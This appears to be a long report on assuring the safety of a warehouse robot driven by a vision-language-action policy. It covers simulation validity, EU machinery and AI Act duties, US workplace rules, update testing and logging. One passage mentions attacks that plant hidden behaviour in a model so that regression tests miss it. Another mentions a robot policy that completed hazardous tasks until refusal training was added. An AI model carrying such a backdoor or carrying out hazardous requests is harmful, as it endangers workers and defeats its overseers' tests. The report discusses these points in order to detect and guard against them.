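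Simulation saves the most time. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated a real-robot comparison of eight policies inside a learned simulator, a model that generates the video the robot's cameras would see, in 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The integrator can also pair each real trial with a simulated run of it. If the outcomes of the paired runs have a correlation of ρ, and simulated runs take negligible time and computing, the number of real trials needed for a given precision falls to 1 − ρ² of the original. At ρ = 0.8, 36 real trials give the precision of 100. This helps with ordinary success rates but saves no trials for rare injuries, because pairs with no real failures can't show whether the simulator would have predicted one.

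### How well simulation has predicted real robots

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real robots. They usually report the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. A high r doesn't mean that the scores are equal. If three policies cause damage in 2%, 4% and 8% of real runs and the rates in simulation are 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, r is exactly 1, but every estimate is a tenth of the real rate.

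Many studies therefore add a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, researchers find the pairs containing it that the simulator puts in the wrong order, take the largest difference in real scores among them, and then average over all policies. If the real scores are 90%, 88% and 60% and the simulator swaps the first two, the result is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or 1.3 percentage points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers use this measure because an ordinary rank correlation treats all ordering mistakes alike, however small the real gap. *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses both measures.

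Predicted and real task success now agree very well. *RoboWorld* reached a correlation of r = 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with real results, and the agreement improved as the test covered more varied tasks and places. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) accurately ranked eight versions of a policy across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. *PolaRiS* (2025) found a strong correlation in six matched pairs of real and simulated environments that the policies had not seen. The predictions in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) differed from real success rates by an average of 2.41 percentage points.

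Simulation scores can be higher or lower than real-world scores. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), four policies scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. By Utomo's figures, Google's planning model scored 42.9% when it directed a simulated robot and 60.0% when it directed a real one.

The most important exception is the rate of safety violations, which simulation predicted poorly in tests by Peng and colleagues. They ran three policies in four matched settings, with 30 runs of each policy per setting in simulation and another 30 on a real arm. Across the twelve pairs of scores, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for tasks completed safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. When one policy broke more rules than another in simulation, it also did so on the real arm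 in only two of six cases.

Part of this disagreement may be noise. With 30 trials, a measured violation rate of 20% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. But the same weaknesses affected the other two measures, which still agreed well. The kind of failure did carry over to the real arm, where one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, as it had in the simulator. The integrator can therefore use simulation to choose between policies and find out how they fail, but a simulated violation rate doesn't belong in the safety case as an estimate of the real one.

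Like LIBERO, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) has no people in its scenes, so it only checks for harm to the robot, the objects and the surroundings. Its rules would need to be extended to cover how close the robot comes to people. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which sorts safety into 13 categories, points out that a policy may complete its task while striking someone nearby. For the example robot, dummies inside the fence remain the better test of whether it would strike a person.

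### Whether the totals matter behind a safety layer

An engineer could object that the example robot doesn't need three million hours of testing, because the makers of the safety layer's parts have already supplied PFH figures for the stop function. Model vendors also favour using a safety layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for example, recommends connecting the policy to safety-critical controllers made for the specific hardware.

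The objection is right for the claim that the robot stops when a person comes within the set distance. For that claim, the integrator's tests mainly have to find systematic faults, which don't take millions of hours to show up. If the scanner distance is 42 cm too short, it is too short every time, so a few stops with the heaviest box will reveal it.

The objection fails for dangers that the layer doesn't control. The scanner can't detect a worker hidden behind a pallet or prevent the gripper from dropping a box on somebody's foot. The policy determines how the gripper holds the box, so only trials of the policy can show how often boxes fall.

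The totals for such dangers are often achievable, because the events are more common and the harm is usually smaller. Suppose the robot lifts 200 boxes an hour. After 1,000 lifts without a drop, the drop rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or one box every 100 minutes. If the integrator and the operator decide that one drop in 1,000 hours is acceptable, they need 600,000 clean lifts. A hundred robots in a fenced test area could do this in 30 hours, which leaves time to repeat the test for each monthly version. For boxes heavy enough to kill, no monthly test could show a low enough rate, so the integrator has to keep people out from under the load or leave those boxes to a forklift.

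## Meeting the legal duties before sale or first use

To sell the example robot in the European Union, the integrator has to turn its analysis and test results into a legal file and sign for the whole machine. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the rules for this, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers every robot first supplied from 20 January 2027, even one of an older design.

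### Who signs for the whole robot

The main duties fall on the manufacturer, which is whoever makes a machine, or has it designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. For the example robot, this is the integrator. If the warehouse operator assembled the robot for its own use, the operator would be the manufacturer instead. A dealer that sells the robot under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties, as does anyone who later makes a substantial modification to it.

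Before the sale, the integrator has to:

1. assess the risks, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee;
2. design the robot to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation;
3. compile technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years;
4. carry out a conformity assessment, with an outside assessor in some cases;
5. sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and supply instructions.

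By signing, the integrator takes responsibility for the robot's compliance. The recitals, which give the European Union's reasons for the rules, add that manufacturers should assess all interactions between components. In the opening case, the integrator was therefore responsible for finding the mismatch between the new reach and the old scanner distance, at least if it could have foreseen the update when it sold the robot.

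Several essential requirements match hazards from the earlier analysis. A box must not fall from the gripper because of a control fault or a lost network connection, so the integrator must define what the robot does when the policy's server stops responding. The safety-related controls must work coherently across the whole assembly, so the arm and base have to stop together. The robot must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It is safer to include the policy's version in that list because the policy controls how the gripper holds a heavy box, although the integrator could argue that the policy doesn't belong there because the safety layer protects people without it.

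### What the suppliers must declare

The arm is partly completed machinery, because it can't do a specific job until someone builds it into a machine. Its maker must meet the essential requirements that are relevant to the arm alone, but not those that only the integrator can meet during assembly. The maker then supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, which states that the arm meets the relevant requirements. The maker is responsible for the accuracy of that declaration but makes no claim about the finished robot.

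A robot body sold without its software counts as a complete machine if it lacks only the upload of software for a specific application that its manufacturer foresaw. A company that sold the arm and base together for unpacking pallets, and left the buyer to download a policy, would therefore be the manufacturer of a machine. A general-purpose arm sold with no particular job in mind would still be partly completed machinery. Makers of general-purpose humanoids could argue for either status, depending on how specific their advertising is.

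Software can also be a product under the Regulation, but only as a safety component. It qualifies if it is intended to perform a safety function, is placed on the market separately, would endanger people if it failed, and isn't necessary for the machine to work. A machine-learned person detector sold as a separate program fits this definition, and its maker has a manufacturer's full duties. The example robot's policy doesn't fit, because it has no safety function and the robot can't work without it.

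| Party | Status under the Machinery Regulation | What it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | None, if its software has no safety function | Nothing |
| Arm maker | Maker of partly completed machinery | Declaration of incorporation, assembly instructions |
| Base maker | The same, or manufacturer if the base can already do a job such as moving pallets | The same, or a declaration of conformity, CE marking and instructions |
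| Scanner maker | Manufacturer of a safety component | Declaration of conformity, CE marking, instructions |
| Integrator | Manufacturer of the robot | Declaration of conformity, CE marking, instructions |
| Warehouse operator | User | Nothing before the sale |

As an employer, the warehouse operator has a separate duty under EU work equipment rules to have the robot inspected after installation and before first use, because its safety depends on how it was installed.

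National authorities can request the source code or programming logic in the technical documentation if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. A policy's weights don't meet that definition, so it isn't clear what an authority could demand about the policy beyond the integrator's own test records.

### When an outside assessor has to be involved

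An outside assessor approved under the Regulation is called a notified body. Whether the manufacturer needs one depends on a list in Annex I.

| Product | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| The example robot with its laser scanner | Not listed | The integrator |
| The scanner, or the safety controller sold separately | Part B | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
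| A safety function that uses "self-evolving" machine learning | Part A | Always a notified body |

The scanner maker's route depends on which standards are harmonised, meaning European standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), about 670 standards were under review for use with the new Regulation, and participants worried that existing standards only partly cover its requirements on cybersecurity and AI. The maker can keep a scanner's certificate under the old directive until it expires, but may also need a supplementary certificate from a notified body if the new requirements apply to the scanner.

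When an integrator builds a self-evolving safety function into a robot, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). An assessor might approve a learned detector without considering how far the arm reaches. If the detector's maker has already had it assessed for separate sale, the integrator doesn't need to repeat the assessment just because it installed the detector.

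Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also have control systems that keep them within a defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct them at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

Most person detectors stop learning before they go on sale, and their weights change only when somebody installs a new version. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so whether such a detector belongs in Part A is open to argument.

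The text favours excluding a trained network that can no longer learn. Part A covers "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the words "self-evolving" would add nothing if every trained network counted. Recital 55 also limits the outside assessment to self-evolving systems and exempts software that cannot learn or evolve.

Those who think a frozen network is not exempt can point to the rest of recital 55, which describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A trained network isn't programmed in the ordinary sense. Recital 54 also lists data dependency and opacity among the reasons for requiring outside assessment, and a frozen network has both.

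Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* takes this broader view. It argues that, under the Regulation, whether a system qualifies depends on what it is capable of, so even a pre-trained model may qualify if it behaves adaptively in operation. Intertek, a testing company that sells compliance services, would gain from a wider duty. It also says that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, so its reading would extend a rule about an unusual kind of software to nearly all machine learning.

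The narrower reading is better for a network that is truly frozen. But a detector that adjusts its own thresholds from images of the warehouse is at least partially self-evolving under either reading, so an integrator should ask the vendor whether anything in the product changes during use. Monthly retraining by the vendor is different because the vendor, not the robot, changes the software.

The answer matters less if the detector's maker sells it separately, because it is then probably in Part B anyway, as a protective device that detects people. The maker would need a notified body until harmonised standards fully cover the detector's use of AI. If the integrator trains a detector for its own robot and never sells it separately, a frozen network seems to be in neither part of the list, and the integrator can assess it alone. The narrow reading therefore removes the outside check in the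 case where no other firm has looked at the detector.

Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page tracking the Commission's forthcoming guide, reported in November 2026 that the expert group had approved the first four chapters but the drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission has confirmed that the guide won't be binding. An integrator planning to rely on a frozen detector should get a notified body's written opinion before selling the robot.

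### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component, as amended in 2026, is wider than the Machinery Regulation's and includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. The example robot's policy could fit this definition, since a dropped box can injure someone. But the policy isn't high-risk, because the robot isn't listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation and needs no outside assessment. A self-evolving person detector in the same robot would be high-risk.

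The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed what follows from that label. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in machinery, only three parts of the Act now apply directly:

- Article 6(1), which decides what is high-risk;
- Article 60a, which lets member states allow supervised tests in real-world conditions;
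- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review.

(Articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes, can apply later.)

The Commission must add the substance of the AI Act's high-risk rules to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

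### For and against the move

The main argument for the change is that one product shouldn't face two sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer face one assessment of a learned safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. The European Union also notes that about 98% of machinery firms are small or medium-sized, and such firms find it hard to deal with two laws at once.

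The saving is probably smaller than this suggests. Before the change, the notified bodies had already agreed that a machinery assessor could check the AI Act's requirements without obtaining a full designation under that Act, so one outside assessment could have covered both laws. The manufacturer mainly avoids reconciling two sets of requirements, documents and standards.

The main argument against the change is that it leaves a gap. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027, but the AI requirements may not apply until August 2028. In between, no rule in the Regulation requires the maker of a learned detector to show, for example, that its training data include people in unusual postures. The detector must still be safe under the general requirements, but its maker has less guidance on how to prove it.

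The same law also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in lifts, medical devices and other Section A products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will be no worse off than those products if the Commission is on time. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements won't apply to machinery in the meantime, because the law contains no fallback. The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation is already behind its original timetable, and the European Union gave delays in preparing standards as one reason for the postponement.

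Until machinery standards on AI exist, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption will be more useful once the Commission has written those requirements.

### The missing duty between AI suppliers

Article 25 of the AI Act would have been the most useful provision for dividing assurance among several firms. It has three main parts.

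1. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that go with it, if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.
2. The original provider must then help the new one. It has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.
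3. The provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a model, tool or component in it must sign a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Regulation 2026/1744 strengthened Article 25 by adding the list of help in its second part and making breaches of its second and third parts punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the same law removed machinery from the article's scope. Article 25 is not among the provisions that still apply directly to machinery, or among those that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation.

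EUROGIP says the change is meant to reorganize obligations, not eliminate them, and that its effect will depend on the delegated acts. That seems fair for requirements such as risk management, but it is harder to see how the acts could restore Article 25. The Commission can add health and safety requirements to Annex III, which the manufacturer has to meet. A company that supplies only a model is not a manufacturer, importer or distributor under the Machinery Regulation, so these requirements wouldn't bind it. The Commission must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, and it could require manufacturers to obtain certain information from their suppliers. Even then, the vendor could refuse, and the integrator's only remedy would be to buy from someone else.

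The loss makes no difference for the example robot as designed, because Article 25 covers only suppliers to high-risk systems and the policy isn't part of one. It would matter if the integrator added a self-evolving person detector built on another company's model. That company would have had a legal duty to agree on access and information, but now the integrator would have to negotiate for both.

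The vendor's duties will also depend on the product its model goes into. If a hospital robot is a medical device and its learned safety function is high-risk, Article 25 will apply to the vendor from August 2028. It could supply the same model for a warehouse robot without that duty. A vendor that sells to both markets has to prepare the documentation for the hospital robot anyway, so the warehouse robot's integrator can reasonably ask for it.

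### Whether a VLA is a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different products. These duties have applied since August 2025. The change for machinery doesn't affect them because the exemption in Article 2(2) concerns AI systems, not models.

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model could cover a VLA that folds laundry, packs boxes and clears tables on several kinds of robot, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that most VLAs fall outside it. Their rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A policy that outputs only movements doesn't meet the second condition, however much computing was used to train it. A model that also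 answers questions or writes out its plans might meet it.

The vision-language backbone inside a VLA is more likely to be a general-purpose model. If it is, its developer has the duties. A model vendor that trains the backbone further normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and then only for its own changes.

Even if a VLA did qualify, the integrator would gain only part of what it needs. The vendor would have to publish a summary of the model's training content, have a copyright policy, and document the model's capabilities and limitations for firms that build on it. An integrator could use this documentation to ask about known failures, but the duties do not specifically cover the arm's reach in each version or the positions of the training cameras. Supervision would also be split between the Commission's AI Office,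 which oversees the models, and national authorities, which remain responsible for machines that contain them, even if one company makes both.

### The United States: duties on the employer

No US authority has to approve a workplace robot before sale, and the manufacturer doesn't have to sign anything like the EU declaration. The main federal duties apply to employers, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces them. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating power during maintenance, and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers.

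Voluntary standards can therefore matter legally. If a worker is hurt, OSHA can cite R15.06 or R15.08 as evidence that the industry recognized the hazard. An employer that ignored these standards would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known about the hazard.

OSHA requires employers to use approved electrical equipment, which usually means equipment that a nationally recognized testing laboratory has listed. For custom-built equipment, OSHA can instead accept the maker's test data, which the employer must keep available for inspection. A listing mostly concerns hazards such as electric shock and fire, so a label on the example robot's charger or controller wouldn't show that anyone had tested the policy or the scanner distance.

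For the example robot, these rules put most of the legal burden on the warehouse operator, which knows the least about the parts. OSHA can also cite the integrator if its technicians work on site and create a hazard there. The makers of the arm, base and scanner mainly have the duties their customers write into contracts, and the model vendor has no federal safety duty before the sale.

An operator in Europe has more legal protection but doesn't automatically get more information. The integrator must show its technical documentation to the authorities on request, while the customer is entitled only to the declaration and the instructions. In both Europe and the United States, an operator that wants to read the risk assessment should make it a condition of the purchase.

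## Updating a component after deployment

The integrator's declaration of conformity describes the robot as sold. The model vendor then sends a new policy every month, and the warehouse operator may also change the robot. After each change, someone has to work out how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

### One monthly update

Suppose the vendor announces version 7, which empties pallets faster and grips bottom-layer boxes differently. Under the interface agreement, the integrator gets 14 days' notice.

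1. The vendor sends the integrator the version's reach and delay, its conversion file and a list of what changed in training. The vendor may have no contract with the warehouse operator, so the integrator has to pass the news on.
2. The integrator goes through the agreement and marks every claim that the change could affect. Engineers call this change impact analysis.
3. It repeats the tests behind those claims.
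4. It approves or rejects the version. No other party should have this power, because only the integrator has claimed that the whole robot is safe.
5. The operator installs the version on one robot during a quiet shift, checks the version numbers and watches for a few days before updating the rest.
6. If the robot behaves oddly, the shift leader restores version 6 at once and tells the integrator afterwards.

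A rollback has to restore the weights and the conversion file together, because old weights with a new file produce the wrong movements. The old version is also untested with anything that has changed since the update, such as a camera that the integrator moved to suit the new version. If the policy runs on the vendor's server, a rollback works only while the vendor keeps the old version available, so the agreement should set a minimum period for keeping it.

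| Claim in the agreement | How version 7 could affect it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor: empties 95 of 100 pallets | Directly | Pallet trials with the safety layer running |
| Vendor: discards remaining commands after a stop | The software around the model may have changed | Stops triggered in the middle of a movement |
| Arm maker: stays in the set space | It can't, because the arm's controller enforces the limit | A check that the setting is unchanged |
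| Scanner maker: assumes a clear view | The arm may now carry boxes in front of the scanner | A check of the scanner's view during the pallet trials |
| Integrator: stop function's PFH | More stops wear out the relays sooner | A count of stops per hour |
| Operator: nobody crouches behind a pallet | A faster robot leaves more empties, so workers come more often | A site walk after the first week |

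An integrator can easily miss the last row, because the new version changes what people do and not just what the robot does.

### Regression testing after retraining

Regression testing means repeating old tests on a new version to check that nothing has got worse. In conventional software, an engineer can repeat only the tests that involve the changed code. A policy's behaviours share the same weights, so retraining can affect any of them, and the integrator has to repeat all the policy's tests. The evidence for the unchanged scanner and brakes remains valid.

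An average score can't replace the separate results, because it weights each case by how often it occurs, not by how dangerous it is.

| Kind of lift | Share of lifts | Failures, version 6 | Failures, version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 90% | 10% | 6% |
| Torn or soft box | 9% | 20% | 15% |
| Heavy box over the walkway | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| All lifts | 100% | 10.8% | 6.8% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the success rate rose from 89.2% to 93.2%, even though the robot now drops heavy boxes over the walkway four times as often.

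### Measured regressions

In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) updated three policies twice each in simulation. An AI agent studied each policy's failed runs and wrote programs that recognized and corrected the common failures, and the researchers then trained the policy on the corrections.

| Tasks | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 two-armed tabletop tasks | 79% | 90% | 93% |
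| 10 kitchen tasks | 79% | 88% | 91% |
| 6 long household tasks | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| One of those six: setting mousetraps | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The average rose every time, but the mousetrap task ended slightly below where it started, with 8, 10 and then 7 successes in 40 runs each. That is weak evidence of a real decline. A tester would need roughly 400 runs of each version to have a good chance of confirming a fall from 25% to 18%. Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. If 50 tasks each have a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, two or three will on average, and the tester should rerun those before rejecting the version.

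The same study found that adding training data can make a policy worse. On a trash-pickup task, one way of generating corrections raised success from 42.5% to 58%, but another, in which the agent solved each failure separately, lowered it to 20%. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistency among the separate solutions. A vendor's statement that it has added training data on low boxes therefore doesn't show that the policy handles them better.

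Safe training data can't guarantee a safer policy either. The policy may break more rules simply because it attempts more, as Peng and colleagues found with SmolVLA. The same happened with π₀, whose violations rose from 16.7% to 23.8% of runs. Writing the safety rule into the training instructions raised π₀.₅'s benchmark score by 12.5 points on jar tasks but lowered it by 8.2 points on stacking tasks.

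A robot can also apply new skills to dangerous requests. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a real arm running π₀ only on safe tasks. The arm then completed 46.0% of those tasks and 39.6% of closely matched hazardous ones, such as mixing cleaning products. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut completion of hazardous tasks to 0.4% and left completion of safe tasks about the same, at 47.4%. An operator that fine-tunes a policy on its own harmless recordings should therefore test it on instructions it ought to refuse.

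A release test also needs a safety score separate from task success. According to *SafeVLA-Bench*, fifteen policies with more than 90% average success on tabletop tasks did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs.

For the example robot, these results suggest setting a separate limit for each dangerous case, so that gains elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it. The integrator should compare each version with the one it originally approved as well as with last month's. If it compared only with last month's and tolerated a two-point decline each time, a policy could lose 24 points in a year without failing a test. The integrator should also keep some tests secret so that the vendor can't train on them.

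Monitoring tools also need retesting after a component is updated. In Qi and colleagues' study, the failure-recognizing programs identified the original policies' failures in 94% to 97% of cases. With the updated policies, the figure fell to between 54% and 72% because the policies failed in different ways. Revising the programs raised the figure to at least 93%. The programs worked on recordings with full knowledge of the simulated scene, so a camera-based monitor in a warehouse might do worse.

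### Changes that the operator makes alone

The warehouse operator can change the robot without telling any supplier. Suppose it raises the top speed from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s to clear a backlog. With steady braking, the stopping time rises to 0.48 s and the stopping distance to 0.29 m. The scanner distance should then be

S = 1.6 × 0.58 + 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.29 + 0.95 = 2.29 m

The setting is still 2.05 m, which is 24 cm too short. The heavier gripper in the earlier calculation left it 42 cm too short.

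A vendor has promised to give notice of its updates, but when an operator changes the robot, the integrator doesn't know about it, and the operator doesn't have the integrator's stopping data. Technical barriers are more dependable than a rule in the handbook. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, so the integrator should lock the speed limit. It can't lock the gripper, but the arm could weigh the gripper at start-up and not run if it is heavier than expected.

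### Substantial modification

Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine already on the market or in use becomes the legal manufacturer. A change is a substantial modification only if it meets three conditions.

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. Dealing with that risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

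The change can be physical or digital, so a retrained or fine-tuned policy can qualify.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Monthly version within limits that the integrator planned for | Not substantial, because the integrator foresaw it |
| Unannounced version with a longer reach, as in the opening case | Probably not substantial, because a longer scanner setting deals with the risk and adds no device |
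| Operator fine-tunes the policy to lift glass bottles | Substantial if the broken glass calls for a screen wired into the stop function |
| Operator fits a heavier gripper | Substantial if the robot then needs a counterweight to keep it from tipping |
| Operator raises the speed | Substantial if the robot needs a second scanner, but probably not if a longer setting is enough |

The third condition depends on the remedy, not on the size of the danger. The opening case probably falls outside the definition of a substantial change, even though a worker was injured. A change that isn't substantial can still be unsafe, and who pays for the injury is a separate question.

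Whoever makes a substantial modification must assess the robot again and declare its conformity on their sole responsibility. If the robot is one machine in a larger assembly and the change affects only the robot's own safety, the duty covers only the robot. The exemption for private individuals who modify their own machines doesn't apply to a warehouse. The test is stricter for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if a change they make might affect compliance. A dealer that swaps the gripper before delivery could easily become a manufacturer this way.

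The Regulation doesn't specify who "carries out" an update that arrives over a network. If the vendor installs it without anyone's consent, the vendor is the obvious candidate. It would then have to assure the safety of an arm and brakes it has never seen, so a cautious vendor has its own reason to wait for the integrator's approval.

### A plan agreed in advance

The Regulation also doesn't specify how precisely a manufacturer must foresee a change. A sentence in the handbook such as "the software may change" would be a weak basis for claiming that the integrator had planned version 7. US medical-device regulation offers a better model, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes it, can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. The FDA proposed this in 2019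 for devices that use machine learning, whose makers want to keep improving them, and its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

A predetermined change control plan describes the planned changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. In the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance also calls for each planned change to be traceable to the methods in the protocol that apply to it.

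| Part | What it contains | Possible content for the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Monthly retraining on box handling, with the same cameras, gripper and instructions, loads up to 15 kg and no reach beyond the set space |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, validate and introduce them | Rules for new recordings, a fixed test set with a limit for each dangerous case, a trial on one robot, and rollback |
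| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | Faster unpacking, weighed against dropped boxes and more frequent visits by workers |

Version 7 fits this plan if it passes the tests. A new gripper, glass bottles or a person detector would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment. The FDA's plans also have limits, and its guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

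The FDA precedent only partly fits the example robot. An FDA reviewer reads the medical plan before the device goes on sale, but the integrator does its own assessment of the robot, so nobody outside the company has to see its plan unless the operator makes that a condition of purchase. The integrator also doesn't do the retraining, so it can commit to a retraining method only if the model vendor has accepted the same terms in the interface agreement. If the vendor has, the plan is good evidence that the integrator foresaw each update, though no EU rule guarantees that an authority will accept that evidence.

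### What the robot should record

After an accident, each firm holds a different part of the story.

| Record | Example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Weights, conversion file, safety software, scanner settings | The vendor knows what it sent; only the robot can show what ran |
| Sensor state | Dirty scanner window, late camera image | Scanner and integrator's software |
| Commands and movements | The policy asked for a reach of 1.1 m and the arm stopped at 0.9 m | Policy software for the first, arm controller for the second |
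| Safety-layer interventions | Scanner stops, space-limit stops, emergency stops | Safety controller |
| Site conditions | Box weight, instruction, a worker's visit | Warehouse operator |

The devices need a common clock. If two clocks differ by 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s travels 20 cm in that time, and nobody can tell whether the stop came before or after the dangerous command. Images take up a lot of space and show workers, so the robot could keep only the last minute and save that minute whenever the safety layer intervenes.

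Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use foundation models. They conclude that such robots often lack unified records of where components came from, histories of model updates and traces of what the software did while running. After a harmful event, it may be hard to find where the failure began, which component contributed and which party is responsible. Existing logs may be incomplete, inaccessible or too private to share.

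EU law fills only part of this gap. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to log data about interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, for five years after each upload. The policy isn't safety software, so that log need not include it. A broader rule requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but it sets no retention period and arguably doesn't cover a policy on a remote server. The five-year log is also only for proving compliance to an authority that asks for it, so the agreement should require a separate log that the suppliers can use.

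For each run, the integrator can record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for every file that affects movement. After an accident, the firms can then prove which combination of files ran. The robot should also reject files without the vendor's digital signature. A signature shows that a file came from the vendor, but not that the vendor's training data was clean. Gong and colleagues describe attacks that plant hidden behaviour in a model while leaving its ordinary performance almost unchanged, so regression tests would probably miss them.

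### Getting a near miss to the firm that can fix it

The operator sees the symptom of a near miss but often can't identify the cause. If the robot keeps stopping, for example, any of several firms might need to fix the problem.

| What happened | What the log shows | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm keeps stopping in front of low boxes | Space-limit stops that began with version 7 | Model vendor |
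| The robot stopped closer to a worker than usual | A normal reaction time but a longer stopping distance | Arm or base maker if the brakes are worn, operator if the boxes are heavier |
| The robot stopped late | A long gap between detection and braking | Integrator |
| A worker pressed the emergency stop | No scanner report beforehand | Integrator and operator, because the worker was probably hidden |

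Under the agreement, the integrator receives these reports, works out the cause and tells all the suppliers within a week. The Regulation requires less. A manufacturer must keep a register of complaints where necessary and keep its distributors informed. If it has reason to believe that a robot doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot, and tell the authorities if people are at risk. None of these duties requires the manufacturer to tell the company that wrote the policy.

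A week is also too long when the fault is in a new version, because the vendor may already be sending that version to other customers. The robots could send the vendor daily counts of safety-layer interventions, sorted by version and without images. One extra space-limit stop at one warehouse looks like chance, but the same increase at twenty sites on the day after an update suggests a fault in the policy. The vendor is the only firm that supplies all twenty, so only it could see the pattern and withdraw the version before someone gets hurt.

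## Working out who is liable for an injury

If the warnings come too late and a worker is hurt, each firm can blame another. Who pays the medical bills depends on product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, and on the rules for workplace injuries.

### An accident with no faulty part

The warehouse operator starts handling larger boxes and fits a heavier gripper. The arm can carry the extra weight, and its handbook lists the longer stopping time. The integrator's handbook sets a combined limit of 15 kg for gripper and box, but the operator has overlooked it and nothing on the robot enforces it. The scanner distance stays at 2.05 m, although the new stopping time requires 2.47 m.

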